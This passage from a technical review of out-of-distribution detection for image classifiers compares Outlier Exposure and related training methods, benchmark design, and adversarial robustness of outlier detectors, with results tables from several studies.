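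A web collection may contain no outliers close enough to the normal data to be worth selecting. Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers for closely related classes, such as bird species, where the hardest outliers are species missing from the training set. When they plotted the network's features, the web outliers surrounded the test outliers that were far from the normal data, but left much of the area occupied by the missing species uncovered.

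Their method, MixOE, fills this gap by blending each outlier with a labelled image. If r is the share of the labelled image, the blend and its target are

$$\tilde{x} = r\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = r\,y + (1-r)\,U$$

where y gives probability 1 to the correct class and U is the uniform distribution. A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of averaging their pixels. The value of r is random and changes at every step. With ten classes and r = 0.6, a blend of a truck and an outlier has a target of 0.64 for truck and 0.04 for every other class.

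This target has the same form as the ideal prediction under the uniform-target loss, with r in place of the in-distribution probability. But MixOE specifies how fast confidence should fall between normal images and outliers, whereas under Outlier Exposure that rate depends on the network.

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues used some held-out classes as near outliers and the other three datasets as far outliers. The table gives the percentage of outliers detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. The MixOE figures are for the patch version.

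| Normal data | Near: ordinary classifier | Near: Outlier Exposure | Near: MixOE | Far: ordinary classifier | Far: Outlier Exposure | Far: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

Outlier Exposure made near outliers slightly harder to detect on all four datasets, while MixOE made them easier to detect. MixOE also raised classification accuracy by 1.1 points on average, perhaps because blends that are mostly normal act as extra training images. The far outliers for birds are an exception, where MixOE scored six points lower than Outlier Exposure.

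MixOE still missed almost three quarters of the unfamiliar birds. Some of the improvement doesn't come from training on outliers, since blending normal images only with one another also helped with near outliers, though less than MixOE did. This blending rarely helped with far outliers.

### Shifting the outliers towards the worst case

Wang and colleagues approached the mismatch through a mathematical bound. They measured the distance between the training outliers and the outliers met in deployment by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss in deployment is at most

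$$\text{best achievable loss in training} + c\,W + \text{sampling error}$$

where the constant c depends on the weight of the outlier term and on how sharply its loss can change between nearby inputs. Training on outliers from the wrong source therefore weakens the guarantee in proportion to the distance.

The DAL method trains against the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the training outliers. This replaces the distance W in the bound with W − ρ, or with zero if ρ is larger than W. For example, if W is 5 and ρ is 2, the distance in the bound becomes 3. However, the training problem becomes harder as ρ grows, so the best achievable loss rises.

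DAL adds a small shift to the network's feature vector for each outlier. It adjusts the shift over ten gradient steps to maximize the uniform-target loss minus a penalty on the shift's size. DAL raises the penalty when the average shift exceeds ρ and lowers it otherwise. The network then trains on the shifted features. These shifts apply to features, unlike the pixel changes used against adversarial outliers.

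On CIFAR-100, with confidence as the detection score for both, DAL missed 29.7% of outliers and Outlier Exposure missed 43.1%. Most of the gain came from house numbers, where the miss rate fell from 46.7% to 19.4%, and from iSUN, where it fell from 48.0% to 26.1%. On Places365 it fell only from 54.3% to 49.4%, and on LSUN it hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 there was less room for improvement, and the average miss rate fell from 4.7% to 2.7%. For near outliers, DAL reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images that a CIFAR-10 classifier missed from 29.4% to 25.5%.

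The bound helps explain the idea but is less useful for explaining these numbers, because it concerns distances between inputs, whereas the algorithm shifts features, which change during training. Users also have to choose ρ by experiment, because they cannot measure the distance to outliers that have yet to appear.

### Synthesising outliers from features

*VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, uses only the labelled data, without collecting or generating outlier images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class and samples new vectors from the region where that distribution gives low likelihood. These "virtual outliers" go straight into the last layer of the network. A small learned function turns the energy of each feature vector into a probability of being normal, and the loss pushes this probability towards 1 for real features and 0 for virtual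 outliers.

VOS works for both image classifiers and object detectors, which locate objects within a picture. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the work as a chapter, reports that VOS reduced FPR95 on object detectors by up to 9.36% compared with the best earlier method. The evidence on classifiers is weaker. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, VOS missed 33.6% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100, while an ordinary classifier's energy score missed 33.2% and 69.8%.

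One possible reason is that real features do not form Gaussian clouds. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* instead looks for directions in which the features of a class hardly vary. It finds them with principal component analysis, which identifies independent directions and ranks them by how much the data spread along them. The method discards the leading directions that together account for about 90% of the variance, then starts at the class centre and moves along one of the remaining directions, or along their average.

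A small step produces a normal-looking vector, and a huge one produces an outlier that is too easy to detect. The method therefore scores each candidate by its squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations along each direction. It then picks a random distance for which this score falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores on held-out normal images. For example, if those percentiles are 16 and 25 and the standard deviation along the chosen direction is 0.5, the distance must be between 4 and 5 standard deviations, or between 2 and 2.5 units.

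The paper compares the same network trained without synthetic outliers, with VOS, and with the new method. The detection score is energy in all three cases, and the figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Normal data | Outliers | No synthesis | VOS | Geometrically constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with a fixed colour | The same digits in other colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Intact industrial objects | Damaged ones | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
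| Dog breeds | Other breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Retinas graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |

VOS greatly improved results on dogs and coloured digits but made them much worse on industrial objects. The new method was never worse than no synthesis, but it had no clear advantage over VOS on dogs, and on industrial objects it gained less than one point over the ordinary network. It also changed both the loss and the synthesis, so the table does not separate their effects. Recoloured digits and damaged objects arguably still belong to the known classes, so only two of the four datasets test new classes. A rival method that generates outlier images with a diffusion model did slightly better on industrial objects, at 96.5%, but needs much more computation.

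### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier receives the outliers it needs to learn about, but they are unlabelled and mixed with normal inputs. Treating the whole mixture as outliers would teach the network to be unsure about normal images too. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces WOODS, which avoids this problem. It uses a labelled training set and an unlabelled mixture in which a share π of the images are outliers.

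WOODS minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts as normal, under two constraints. The detector may reject at most 5% of the labelled normal images, and the classification loss may not exceed twice its value before fine-tuning. Suppose that outliers make up 10% of the mixture (π = 0.1) and the detector accepts 95% of normal images. If it also accepts every outlier, it accepts 0.9 × 95% + 10% = 95.5% of the mixture. If it rejects every outlier, it accepts 85.5%. The first constraint prevents it from rejecting many more normal images, so it can reach the lower figure only by rejecting the outliers.

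A count of accepted images has no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces it with a smooth function of the energy, with the boundary between normal images and outliers at zero. It enforces each constraint with a penalty whose weight grows while the network violates that constraint. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for a two-class version, that the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/π, so it grows as outliers become rarer.

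On CIFAR-100, with a mixture that was 10% outliers of the same kind as the test outliers, WOODS missed 11.5% of outliers, compared with 18.9% for Outlier Exposure on the same mixture. WOODS also had higher accuracy, at 74.8% against 71.7%, as one would expect if Outlier Exposure was flattening predictions on normal images.

WOODS's advantage over Outlier Exposure depends on the mixture being impure. In another experiment, the outliers in the mixture were random web images and the test outliers came from five other datasets. With 10% outliers in the mixture, the average miss rate was 54.3% for WOODS and 73.6% for Outlier Exposure. When the mixture consisted entirely of outliers, the rates were 46.6% and 45.0%. WOODS is unnecessary when a clean collection of outliers is available. Even perfectly separating the outliers from the rest of the mixture helps much less if later outliers come from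 a different source.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used some known outliers for validation, which a system with only unlabelled data would not have. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls the assumptions of WOODS the most realistic of any method in its study of plant disease classifiers. However, about half of the mixture it used was outliers, probably far more than most deployed classifiers receive.

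## Performance on realistic outliers not seen in training

A classifier in use will encounter kinds of outliers that were not in its training data, so training on outliers is only worthwhile if the effect generalizes to them. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers also learned to reject nearly everything from the unseen datasets, including Gaussian noise. But a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs.

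Lee and colleagues suspect that house numbers do not cover the other outliers well enough. A Tiny ImageNet photograph looks much more like a CIFAR-10 image than like a house number. If CIFAR-10 images are the training outliers, the photograph has a low in-distribution probability q, and the network learns to be unsure about it. If CIFAR-10 is the normal data and house numbers are the outliers, the photograph's q is high, and the loss does not train the network to be unsure about it.

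The failure on CIFAR-10 is probably an extreme case. The classifier was only about 80% accurate, and its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 39.6% before the outlier loss and 31.8% after it, both worse than guessing. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, are 95% accurate and have an average AUROC of 88% on near outliers.

### Rules for a fair test

If the training outliers include the same classes as the test outliers, the network can learn to recognise those classes, and the test becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. For version 1.5, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 related to the CIFAR classes. The training outliers for both CIFAR datasets come from the remaining 597 classes.

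The outliers used for tuning should be different from those used for testing. Lee and colleagues tuned on their test datasets and reported only the best test result for each method. OpenOOD v1.5 instead provides validation outliers from classes that are not in the test sets. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes.

The test outliers also have to be real outliers. Suppose 10% of the "outliers" for a CIFAR-10 classifier show cats, trucks or other known classes. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of normal images would also accept about 95% of these, so its measured miss rate would be 9.5%. A worse detector that wrongly rejected the trucks would get a better score. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

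Papers should report results for near and far outliers separately, since an average over mostly far sets can hide a failure on near ones. Each near group in OpenOOD v1.5 includes a set from the same source as the normal data, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising a different style of picture.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) object in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that "near" and "far" have no definition independent of the model, and that the choice of test datasets is fairly arbitrary. They define near outliers as images that look like the normal data but differ in meaning, and train a GAN to generate them. They judge meaning by the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers, measured as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two networks, the disagreement is log 2, or 0.69,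 if one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", and zero if both give each class 50%.

Detectors that did very well on the standard datasets did worse on these generated images, although the ranking of the models stayed similar. However, some of the generated images may not be real outliers. An ensemble can also disagree about an odd-looking cat, and the GAN provides no label to show whether the image is a cat.

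### Outlier Exposure on OpenOOD v1.5

Under these rules, Outlier Exposure still improves detection on CIFAR, but hardly at all on ImageNet-200. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged over three training runs. For the ordinary classifier, the detection score is its confidence.

| Normal data | Near: ordinary classifier | Near: Outlier Exposure | Far: ordinary classifier | Far: Outlier Exposure |
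|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The large gain on near outliers for CIFAR-100 fits this explanation, because one of the two near sets is Tiny ImageNet. It shares no classes with the training outliers, but both sets of photographs come from ImageNet, which makes the test easier than one with photographs from a different source.

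On far outliers, several methods that use no training outliers did better. G-ODIN, a version of ODIN that changes how the classifier is trained, reached 85.7% on CIFAR-100. ASH, which removes and rescales some of an existing network's internal features at test time, reached 93.9% on ImageNet-200.

Other methods that use training outliers did not do better than Outlier Exposure. MixOE, which had clearly helped with closely related species and vehicles, scored only 88.7% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, barely above the ordinary classifier. Another method, UDG, did worse than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet-200, scoring 74.3% on near outliers, and its classification accuracy fell from 86.4% to 68.1%.

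Data augmentation can provide some of the same benefit. RegMixup, which adds blends of normal training images, raised the AUROC of confidence on ImageNet-200 to 84.1% for near outliers and 90.8% for far ones. Its gain on near outliers was about half of Outlier Exposure's, but it also improved AUROC on far outliers, where Outlier Exposure lowered it. RegMixup's accuracy was also higher, at 87.3% compared with 85.8% for Outlier Exposure.

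The benchmark has no results for outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets, and knew of no outlier training method that had succeeded at that scale. They also leave text to a later version, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the large gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found for text classifiers in 2018 would also appear under the same rules.

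### Separating the features of outliers

More recent methods do train with outliers on ImageNet-1K, and they act on the network's internal features as well as its outputs. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on neural collapse, a regularity in which a well-trained classifier's feature vectors for each class gather around the direction of that class's weight vector in the last layer. With ten classes, the normal features therefore occupy about ten dimensions of a much larger space. When Wu and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained with Outlier Exposure, unseen outliers lay further from the normal data than before, but still in almost the same few dimensions.

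They therefore add a penalty that pushes outliers into the unused dimensions:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\cos(z, w_k)|$$

where z is the outlier's feature vector and $w_k$ is the weight vector of class k. The penalty is zero when z is perpendicular to all the weight vectors. Apart from the bias terms, every logit is then zero too, so the prediction is close to uniform. The reverse does not hold, because logits can be equal without being zero. The feature penalty is thus stricter than the uniform-target loss, which Wu and colleagues keep alongside it. On CIFAR-100, their method missed 29.6% of outliers on average, 8.2 percentage points fewer than Outlier Exposure.

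In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn the dimensions from the data. Their method, RecOE, fits one subspace to the features of normal images and another to the features of training outliers. A feature vector's reconstruction error is the squared length of the part that lies outside a subspace. The detection score is the error under the outlier subspace minus the error under the normal one, so a high score indicates a normal input.

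Suppose each subspace has a single direction, the two are perpendicular, and a feature vector has a component of 0.8 along the normal direction and 0.6 along the outlier direction. Its error is 0.6² = 0.36 under the normal subspace and 0.8² = 0.64 under the outlier subspace. The score is 0.28, so the vector looks more normal than not. (The actual method also subtracts an average feature vector for each group.)

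RecOE trains the network and the subspaces together. The loss reduces each group's error under its own subspace, and a hinge term penalises any error below a margin m under the other group's subspace. RecOE has no uniform-target loss, so it does not directly train the class probabilities to be uncertain on outliers.

The margin is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet-1K. If the published formulas are right, 5 is too large to work as a margin. The method scales every feature vector to length 1 before subtracting an average of such vectors, so the result has a length of at most 2 and an error of at most 4. The hinge term therefore never reaches zero on ImageNet-1K, and minimizing the loss always favors a larger error.

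Shen and colleagues compared RecOE with many other methods. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. FPR95 is the share of outliers missed, averaged over five outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, FPR95 | ImageNet-1K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 52.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ (distance between normalised features and the training data) | No | 19.6 | 49.5 | 88.1 |
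| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 13.8 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Energy margins | Yes | 18.2 | 66.9 | 79.9 |
| Wu and colleagues' feature separation | Yes | 9.0 | 60.2 | 83.3 |
| RecOE | Yes | 4.4 | 36.3 | 91.1 |

RecOE has the lowest miss rate on both datasets. On ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis++ did better than every method in the table that used outliers except RecOE. The comparison may be unfair to Mahalanobis++, because its classifier was only 68.7% accurate, while the networks fine-tuned with outliers were 74% to 76% accurate.

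Outlier Exposure already missed none of the iSUN or resized LSUN images, so two of the five sets in the CIFAR-10 average could not improve. Most of RecOE's advantage comes from Places365, where the miss rate fell from 44.9% to 8.3%. None of the five sets is among the usual near outliers for CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet-1K, it is less clear that the test outliers were unseen in training. The training outliers came from ImageNet-21K, which has many thousands of classes, and Shen and colleagues do not describe removing the test classes from it. ImageNet-21K covers wildlife in detail, and RecOE missed only 7.9% of the wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. It missed 51.7% of the images from Places and 55.1% from Textures, while Mahalanobis++ missed only 5.7% from Textures.

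A separate test on near outliers has the same problem. RecOE missed 41.2% of them, compared with 63.3% for the next-best method, but the paper doesn't name the datasets. SSB-hard, a common near-outlier set for ImageNet, is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so if the test used it, RecOE may have trained on the same classes. In the corresponding test on far outliers, RecOE missed 31.5% and Mahalanobis++ missed 27.9%.

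Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment without ImageNet-21K, using 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as training outliers. RecOE missed fewer outliers than Outlier Exposure (63.6% compared with 69.2%), but its AUROC was lower (80.8% compared with 85.8%), which reversed their AUROC ranking from the experiment with ImageNet-21K. RecOE's large advantage on ImageNet-1K therefore seems to depend on the broader collection of outliers in ImageNet-21K.

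### The effect of the training recipe

The apparent benefit of training on outliers also depends on the ordinary classifier used for comparison. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They used eight outlier sets, ranging from near outliers to handwritten digits and synthetic images. None of the classifiers had been optimised for outlier detection, so the study concerns Outlier Exposure only indirectly.

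Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better. Krumpl and colleagues found this only among classifiers up to the accuracy of the standard recipe (76.2%), for which the rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38. Among more accurate classifiers, the correlation was −0.08. Recipes that blend training images, such as MixUp and CutMix, can raise accuracy but also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes normal images and outliers overlap more.

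The gains from RegMixup in OpenOOD v1.5 are compatible with this because the effect depends on the detector. RegMixup improved detection by confidence on ImageNet-200 but lowered the AUROC of ASH from 82.4% to 79.4% on near outliers. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the particular combination of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. The type of outlier explained 34%. ASH and several other detectors were at or near their best with the standard recipe, presumably because researchers had developed them on classifiers trained that way.

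An advantage over existing detectors measured with one ordinary classifier may therefore be smaller or larger with another. This matters for the RecOE comparison because its ordinary ImageNet classifier was more than seven percentage points less accurate than the standard one.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the normal images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Confidence distinguished outliers from correctly labelled images with an AUROC of 90.7%, and from mislabelled images with an AUROC of 67.7%. For GRAM, a detector based on statistics of the features at several depths, both figures were 89.7%. Confidence is low for ambiguous normal images as well as for outliers, so it partly detects difficulty. The same would apply to a network trained with the uniform target, because its ideal confidence also depends on the class probability.

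### Plant diseases

Benchmarks such as CIFAR have broad classes, whereas many real classifiers have a narrow task. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests several methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel them with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets, with flowers as the near set (the outliers most similar to the leaves).

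All the methods used ResNet-18, a small network, pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy is averaged over the five classes, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
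| Outlier Exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Reject class | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Training on a small, unrelated set of outliers clearly helped with all three unseen datasets. Energy margins did better than the uniform target, especially on flowers, where their FPR95 was 21.2%, compared with 84.7% for the uniform target. The study set the two energy limits to the median energies that the ordinary classifier gave to normal images and to outliers in a validation set. This avoids copying limits such as −23 and −5 from a network whose logits have a different scale.

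The reject class was almost perfect. The study treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, which seems too generous to the other methods, because Outlier Exposure and the energy margins used the same 1,600 outliers and none of the methods trained on the test datasets. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the reject-class network started from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned the leaf classifier at a lower learning rate. Even so, this is the strongest recent result for a reject class.

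Some of the gain did not need outliers. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%, close to the result of Outlier Exposure. These outputs don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be low at once. (The study's text gives 58% for the ordinary classifier on flowers, which conflicts with the 41.5% in its table. The improvement is large in either case.)

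The ordinary network's features also contained information that was missing from its confidence scores. A score based on the distance in feature space to the five nearest training images had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. Fine-tuning with energy margins raised this to 98%, so the outlier loss changed the features as well as the outputs.

For most methods, cars were about as hard to reject as flowers, although cars look nothing like leaves. How similar two kinds of picture look to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are for a network to separate.

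### Unknown objects in street scenes

An object detector has to locate objects in an image as well as classify them. Training usually treats everything outside the known classes as background, so the detector may make no prediction for an unfamiliar obstacle, which leaves no confidence score to lower. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reject class to the detector and trains it to locate outliers.

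The artificial outliers come from edited street photographs. A language model lists 90 objects that would be unusual on a street, an image generator paints them onto the road or over existing objects, and a second detector checks the result and draws a box around each outlier. The main training set contains 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial outliers.

The test images contain real outliers. Detectors are scored by average precision (AP), which falls when they miss objects, draw false boxes or place boxes badly. On the three test sets of the public OoDIS benchmark, the detector's best AP scores were 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the best earlier method. The detector's scores are the best from three versions, and no single version achieved all three.

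A smaller comparison, on a set of road obstacles, shows more clearly what the artificial outliers contribute. The detector trained with them found 474 of 557 objects and drew 471 false boxes. VOS, which makes outliers from features instead of pictures, found 16 objects. A detector trained only on known classes found 142 when every box it drew was counted as an outlier. This is good evidence that outliers painted into a scene can teach a network to find real ones.

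Ilyas and colleagues also checked for overlap between the training and test data. Of their 90 kinds of artificial outlier, 20 also occur in the test sets. They retrained without these 20, then repeated the experiment, this time removing 20 kinds that do not occur in the test sets. The table gives AP in per cent for one version of the detector.

| Artificial outliers | Road obstacles | Unusual objects in web images | Lost cargo and other small objects |
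|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Without the 20 that occur in the test sets | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Without 20 others | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

Removing the overlapping kinds did only slightly more harm than removing the others. With another version of the detector, AP on the third set fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the overlapping kinds and to 25.1% without the others, which suggests that variety mattered more than overlap. The same control would be useful for RecOE on ImageNet-1K.

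The control covers only the artificial outliers. Two versions of the detector started from weights trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs whose classes include sheep. One of the test sets contains flocks of sheep on the road, so these versions had already learned to recognise sheep, though they had not seen them as outliers.

Correct labels for the outliers also mattered. The image generator sometimes painted a new car where it should have replaced one, and the checking step found 1,307 such cases. Restoring the original cars raised the AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Adding the reject class lowered average AP on the known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%, mostly because of rare classes whose objects the outliers had replaced.

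### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large general dataset can improve detection without any training outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models on ImageNet-1K against an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was much better on far outliers when it classified images by the names of the classes, but its results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, was better on both kinds after the researchers trained a linear classifier on its features.

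Mukhoti and colleagues cite even stronger results from Fort and colleagues, who in 2021 fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The AUROC was about 96% with CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, and over 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as outliers. In OpenOOD v1.5, Outlier Exposure with a much smaller network averaged 88.3% on near outliers for CIFAR-100. The outlier sets are not identical, but pretraining appears to help at least as much as training on outliers does.

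However, a large pretraining collection probably contains aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so these models may already have learned the CIFAR-10 classes that are used as unknown classes in the test. This is not a problem for a system that will only encounter common objects, but the scores may overstate performance on objects that are rare in the pretraining data.

Fort and colleagues also tried few-shot outlier exposure, in which the pretrained model learns from a handful of images of each outlier class. Because the test used these same outlier classes, the experiment measures how quickly a pretrained model can learn to recognise known outliers, which is useful when an operator can name them in advance. It does not test whether the effect carries over to unanticipated classes.

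## Outliers altered by an adversary

An adversary can take an outlier that a classifier rejects and change it slightly until the classifier is confident enough to accept it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure in this way. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range, but it raised the share of outliers the classifier accepted from 3.7% to 99.9%.

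The attacker in most of these studies knows the network's weights and solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \max_k\, p_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

where x is the original outlier, i runs over the pixel values and ε is the limit. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, and 8/255, or about 0.031, is a common limit in research on attacks. The limit has to be small enough for the altered image to remain an outlier. If the attacker could turn a house number into a truck, the classifier would be right to call it one.

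For an attacked AUROC, researchers replace each outlier with the most confidently classified version that the attack found, then rank the pairs as before.

### Low confidence at a point and around it

The uniform-target loss makes the logits equal at each training outlier, but it does not directly limit how fast they change nearby. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier 10% for every class, and moving any pixel value in the right direction raises the truck logit relative to the other nine at a rate of 0.1 per unit. Changing one value by 8/255 puts the truck logit only 0.003 above the others. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount puts it 9.6 above them, and the confidence becomes 99.9%. If each value can change by at most 0.01, the difference is 3.1 and the confidence is 71%.

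A real network is not linear, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time. This is projected gradient ascent:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Here J is the score that the attacker wants to raise, s is the step size, and Π moves any value that has crossed its limit back to the limit. If a pixel value starts at 0.50 and can change by at most 0.03, two upward steps of 0.02 take it to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which Π reduces to 0.53. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, a tiny gradient moves a value as far as a large one, though a gradient of zero does not move it.

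The procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point within the limit. The AUROC under attack is therefore always an optimistic estimate, which a better attack can only lower.

### Training on the worst case near noise

Hein and colleagues built the attack into training. Their simpler scheme, which they call CEDA, penalises the logarithm of the largest probability on blurred noise images. Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training (ACET) penalises the highest value it can find near each noise image z:

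$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{noise}}\Big[\max_{|u_i - z_i| \le 0.3}\; \log \max_k\, p_k(u)\Big]$$

At each training step, the method runs the attack on the noise images and then updates the network to lower its confidence on the resulting images. The attack takes 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to change a pixel value by the limit of 0.3. A change of that size would visibly alter a photograph, but the altered noise still looked nothing like the training classes.

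The table gives AUROC in per cent on noise and on attacked noise. The test attack used the same limit of 0.3 but ran for 200 steps.

| Training data | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | CEDA, clean | CEDA, attacked | ACET, clean | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 3.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 94.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 3.5 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
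| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Except on MNIST, training on unaltered noise gave almost no protection against attacked noise. The CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA had a mean confidence of 10.0% on noise, the lowest possible value, but 98.5% on attacked noise. With ACET, mean confidence on attacked noise was 11.2%. The error rate on ordinary test images differed from that of the standard network by less than half a percentage point on every dataset.

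These results are for noise. On real outliers, the benefit was uneven even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on house numbers rose from 85.0% to 97.8% with CEDA and 98.1% with ACET, but on CIFAR-100 images it stayed at about 85% with all three kinds of training. ACET's worst-case search helped more when the normal data was house numbers, raising the AUROC on LSUN classrooms to 99.7%, from 98.4% with CEDA.

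ACET also delays the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts, but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, the researchers had to scale up random noise by a median factor of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, compared with 8.1 without ACET. The median factor rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Attacking normal images too

An attacker may also want the system to reject a normal image, for example to make a car ignore a road sign. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore attack normal images to lower the classifier's confidence and outliers to raise it.

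Outliers altered by an adversary are a much harder test. Suppose a network is 90% confident about a normal image and 30% confident about an outlier. An attack that raises its confidence on the outlier to 60% still leaves the two in the right order, and so does one that lowers its confidence on the normal image to 50%. If both attacks happen together, the outlier scores higher than the normal image, and the detector ranks them wrongly.

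Their method, ALOE, trains against both attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\Big[\max_{x'}\, -\log p_y(x')\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{x'}\, -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

Each x′ must stay within the limit around its x. The first term alone is adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, and the second is Outlier Exposure applied to attacked outliers. The weight λ is 0.5, and the training outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

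The table compares ALOE with its parts, using confidence as the detection score. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over six sets of real images. The attack took ten steps and altered both groups by at most 1/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
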